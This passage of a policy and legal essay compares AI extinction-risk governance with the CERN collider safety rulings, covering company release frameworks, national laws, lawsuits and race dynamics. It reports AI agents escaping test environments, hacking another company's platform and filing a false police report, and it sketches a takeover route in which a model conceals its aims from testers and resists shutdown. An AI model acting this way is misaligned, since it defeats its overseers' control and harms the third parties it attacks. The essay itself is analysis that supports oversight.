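Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of employees reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy in 2025 left the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". If they chose to go ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors.

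Outsiders know whom to hold responsible at OpenAI for accepting the risk. In that respect it is better than CERN, where nobody took responsibility for accepting it. But the person responsible at OpenAI also runs the business that would profit from the release, and he needs no consent from anyone outside the company.

The companies also choose when to test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares their rules, which are based on effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI was to repeat its tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold.

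A decision about whether to release a model may come too late. The LHC could do no harm until its beams collided, but a capable model can escape or help build its successor while its developer is still training it or using it internally. According to a lawsuit discussed below, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice.

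According to Ziosi and colleagues, established risk-management standards have an organization set its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. AI companies seem to have neither set a limit on acceptable risk nor estimated the risk. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the New York City Council how big the risk of losing control was.

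### What the law requires

No law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires developers to get government approval before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models.

| Jurisdiction | What a developer must do | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general safety duty specific to frontier models | No |
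| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Yes, as one kind of catastrophic risk |
| European Union | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents | Yes, under the code of practice |
| Britain | No dedicated AI law; companies let a government institute test models voluntarily | The institute studies it, but cannot forbid a release |

A 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to notify the federal government of very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not prescribe particular tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and later backed a safety accord, which IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) describes as voluntary.

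California's law, in force since January 2026, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. It places the same requirements on a company whether the risk is 51 deaths or human extinction. By contrast, the German judges in the collider case held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act.

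The European Union comes closest to outside control. From August 2026, its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers, fine them and, if necessary, make them restrict or withdraw a model. But a company can start developing a model without permission, and the code of practice lets each company set its own criteria for an acceptable risk. None of these laws sets a probability of extinction above which a company must stop.

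European and Californian law at least recognizes that people might lose control of an AI system, whereas the environmental assessments of the LHC dealt only with conventional harms.

### Attempts to move the decision to governments

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reports that Sanders had already urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers called for international coordination to slow frontier AI. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, told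 Democracy Now! that creating it should be as illegal as building a nuclear bomb.

A ban removes the need to agree on a probability, as the German complainant's proposed energy ceiling would have done for the LHC. But superintelligence is harder to measure than collision energy. A law that bans only finished superintelligence may apply too late, while one that bans precursors may cover useful products. A November 2026 article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban is also difficult to define, because companies already use AI in their research and lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work people must still do.

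The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international approach to AI on 30 November 2026. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 countries have about two-thirds of the world's population, whereas CERN's members in 2008 had about 7%. But CERN's convention created a Council with the power to stop the collider. Burnham has proposed principles, which would leave the companies in charge unless governments also agreed who could refuse a model and how to enforce the refusal.

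Hastings-Woodhouse describes a stronger body for a scenario in which the US government takes over developing AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject the training of each new model. The project would need a safety case at each stage, and a team separate from the one managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

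A government-appointed board with the power to refuse would fill the main gap in CERN's procedure, because someone would have to consider the risk estimate and decide whether the work could go ahead. It would also repeat a weakness of the American system for colliders, in which the Department of Energy both ran the laboratory and judged its safety. A government racing a foreign rival might appoint a board that rarely refuses. The expert members might also be as reluctant to stop the work as CERN's reviewers were, so the board would need some members from outside the field.

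### Extinction in the courtroom

Courts have heard arguments about AI and human extinction, but none has ruled on how likely it is. The most prominent example is Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he co-founded as a charity and accused of wrongly becoming a business. His expert witness, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, discussed extinction in pre-trial testimony, according to PC Gamer.

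OpenAI asked the judge to exclude such testimony. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* recounts that the company called Russell's views speculative and alarmist, although its own chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public warning about extinction. On 30 April 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She accepted that there were risks and thought a federal court might one day hold a trial on them.

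Her ruling concerned relevance, so it does not show that she considered the fear unscientific. The case was about a charitable trust, and OpenAI could have broken its promises whether or not AI was dangerous. In May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). He said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The risk was more directly relevant in the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher. She belongs to Stop AI, which KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) describes as a nonviolent group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* states that police offered to let them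 continue on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused.

Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, and reasonably believed the act was necessary. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer had subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

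Russell testified for the defence, but the jury convicted the protester of all four misdemeanours in June 2026. The judge dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a 14-day sentence, of which she was to serve seven days. She began it on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

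The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. It is unclear whether the judge let them consider necessity. Even if he did, they could have agreed with all of Russell's testimony and still convicted her, because locking one door for a few hours was very unlikely to prevent extinction and she could have protested legally on the pavement. She later lobbied City Hall, which suggests that she saw a legal alternative.

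Climate protesters have met similar objections, with mixed results. The D.C. Bar describes a case in which activists blocked a railway to an oil terminal by building a garden on the tracks. The judge allowed a necessity defence, and the trial ended without a verdict after five jurors voted to acquit and one to convict. California's courts have been less receptive. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* reports that the court ruled against an activist who had entered private property. But the judges held that his good-faith belief that he was acting legally might still be a defence to trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. He had first obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor. Kaufmyn was convicted of the same kind of trespass, so a later protester might try this argument, although it would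 concern the protester's beliefs about the law, not the dangers of AI.

Two suits from November 2026 have a better chance of producing a useful ruling, because they concern things that AI systems have already done. California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack.

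Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco state court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege a long series of incidents in which models acted without human control. One model allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another allegedly gained access to an Australian government health database. The groups want an injunction, but private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they lost money or property. Showing that everyone may die would generally not be enough on its own.

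### An American suit under the collider rulings

No court has applied the collider rulings to an AI company, so the rest of this discussion of American and German law is analysis.

A lawsuit against an AI company would avoid some of the obstacles Wagner faced. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California and no treaty immunity, so a plaintiff can serve them with legal papers and a judge can order them to stop. But Wagner's main claim would fail again. The environmental law he used applies to major federal actions, and a private company's model is even less of a federal action than a collider for which the federal government paid 9% of the cost. The plaintiff would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence or nuisance.

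In a federal court the plaintiff would also need standing, and its three parts would not all be equally hard to show.

A plaintiff could show **causation** much more easily against an AI company, which builds and controls its own model. In the collider case, the Ninth Circuit held that American agencies could not be responsible for a machine that CERN had built and controlled. Causation is harder to show if the feared disaster requires a terrorist to misuse the model, or if the plaintiff sues the government for failing to regulate.

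**Remedy** becomes easier too, but competition complicates it. A company could argue that stopping it would be useless because its rivals would carry on. Suppose five developers each pose an independent 1% risk of extinction. The total risk is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Stopping one company would reduce the total risk to 3.9%, or by about 80 million expected deaths. The reduction would be smaller if the company's staff and customers moved to its rivals. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though other countries' emissions were growing, because a partial reduction in the risk was enough. The court also gave Massachusetts some leeway because it was a state, and a private plaintiff might not get the same treatment.

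Injury remains the hardest part. The plaintiff could offer far more evidence than Wagner did, including warnings from leading specialists, statements by the company's staff and a record of real incidents. In a 2013 case about government surveillance, the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". A 10% chance of death within ten years would surely count as substantial if a judge believed it. But the company would ask how the witness had calculated the figure, and Hinton has called all such numbers wild guesses.

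If an AI agent hacked a business, the business could easily prove an injury, but it could not use the break-in to obtain a ban on superintelligence. American courts require standing for each remedy a plaintiff seeks, and a past injury justifies an order about the future only if the injury is likely to happen again. The business might still get an order for better containment.

Even a plaintiff with standing could fail to get a preliminary injunction. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision on Navy sonar, the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely. A judge who gave "likely" its ordinary meaning would not consider a 10% chance of extinction enough, and would let the company continue.

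### The German test applied to AI

German law would be more favourable to someone who feared extinction from AI. Under paragraph 13 of the 2010 decision, the state must act if there is a comprehensible account of how an apocalyptic event could happen and experts either discuss the event as possible or cannot completely exclude it.

AI meets the first condition much more clearly than black holes did. Nobel laureates, company researchers and a good part of the field discuss extinction as a possibility, and they have answered critics in public for years. The second condition is more open to dispute. Researchers can describe a comprehensible route in which a model acquires aims its developers did not intend, conceals them during testing, gains control of computers and money, and prevents people from shutting it down. Reported incidents provide some evidence for the early steps. A government could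 reply that the later steps are a hypothetical chain of events and so count as residual risk.

That reply is fairly strong for models already on the market, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged incapable of escaping human control. The reply is weaker for superintelligence, because the danger comes from the abilities that companies are trying to create. A complainant should therefore challenge the plan to build superintelligence, not today's chatbots.

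The state's duty would then depend on its own role. If it takes part in the risky activity, it must take suitable precautions or abstain. If the danger comes from private companies, it must protect people from them but has wide freedom in choosing how. The German government would point to the EU's AI Act, and judges would intervene only if such measures were wholly unsuitable or fell far short of protecting people. A complainant could answer that an apocalyptic event must be practically excluded, and that no European rule requires a developer to show this. METR's finding that Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment would be useful evidence.

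Oddly, a national AI project would therefore face a stricter constitutional test than a private one. If Germany built a superintelligence itself to keep it under public control, the duty to abstain could apply. It would probably not apply if the government bought AI services for its offices.

A win in a German court would also have limited reach, since the leading developers are American and Chinese. The court could require the government to seek stricter European rules, and the EU could deny a company access to its market, but neither could stop training in California. Still, the fact that the risk comes from abroad might not excuse the government from acting. In its 2021 climate decision, the Federal Constitutional Court held that other countries' emissions did not relieve Germany of its own responsibility. That reasoning relied on a constitutional clause about the environment, so judges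 might not extend it to AI.

### If one developer stops, will another go ahead?

CERN could have spent another year on its safety case without anyone else running the feared collisions in the meantime. Fermilab's older collider near Chicago was competing with it to find the Higgs boson, but had only about a seventh of the LHC's design energy, too little to produce those collisions.

AI companies have no such assurance. Russell told the court in Musk's case that whichever company first matched human intelligence "would have a very big advantage", according to SecurityWeek. Some developers therefore argue that they are justified in taking a risk they would otherwise reject. They say that if they stop, less careful companies or hostile governments will get there first, the danger will be at least as great, and the cautious developers will have lost their influence over it.

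The argument can be sound. Suppose a careful developer expects a 10% risk of catastrophe if it stays out. If it joins, it adds an independent 3% risk of its own, but it discovers safety methods that reduce the risk from its rivals to 6%:

1 − (0.97 × 0.94) ≈ 8.8%

Joining then makes everyone safer. But if the rivals' risk falls only to 8%, joining raises the total to 10.8%. With these figures, the developer has to reduce its rivals' risk below about 7.2% to justify taking part. It therefore has to show both that others would go ahead and how much its participation improves their behaviour, and it has an obvious motive to exaggerate the improvement.

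It may well make their behaviour worse. Musk testified that he conceived OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because he feared that AI could kill everyone. This added another company to the race, and he later founded one more. Each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and all of them can justify themselves in the same way. None would stop alone, even though every company might prefer that all of them stop.

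The argument also does not make the total risk acceptable. If the choice is between a 10% risk and an 8.8% risk, the public may reasonably refuse both and ask a government to stop all the developers within its reach. A company that sincerely believes the argument should support such a law and promise to stop if its rivals do. A law would also spare companies the antitrust questions that might arise if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

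Competition between countries is harder to control. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 advised the government to race to build human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Winning the race makes sense if the main danger is an enemy using the technology, but it doesn't protect against losing control, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten Americans wherever it was built. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends keeping open the option to quit the race and developing ways to verify an international agreement, possibly with controls built into AI chips. Without verification, a government that wanted to wait would have to trust its rivals to wait too.
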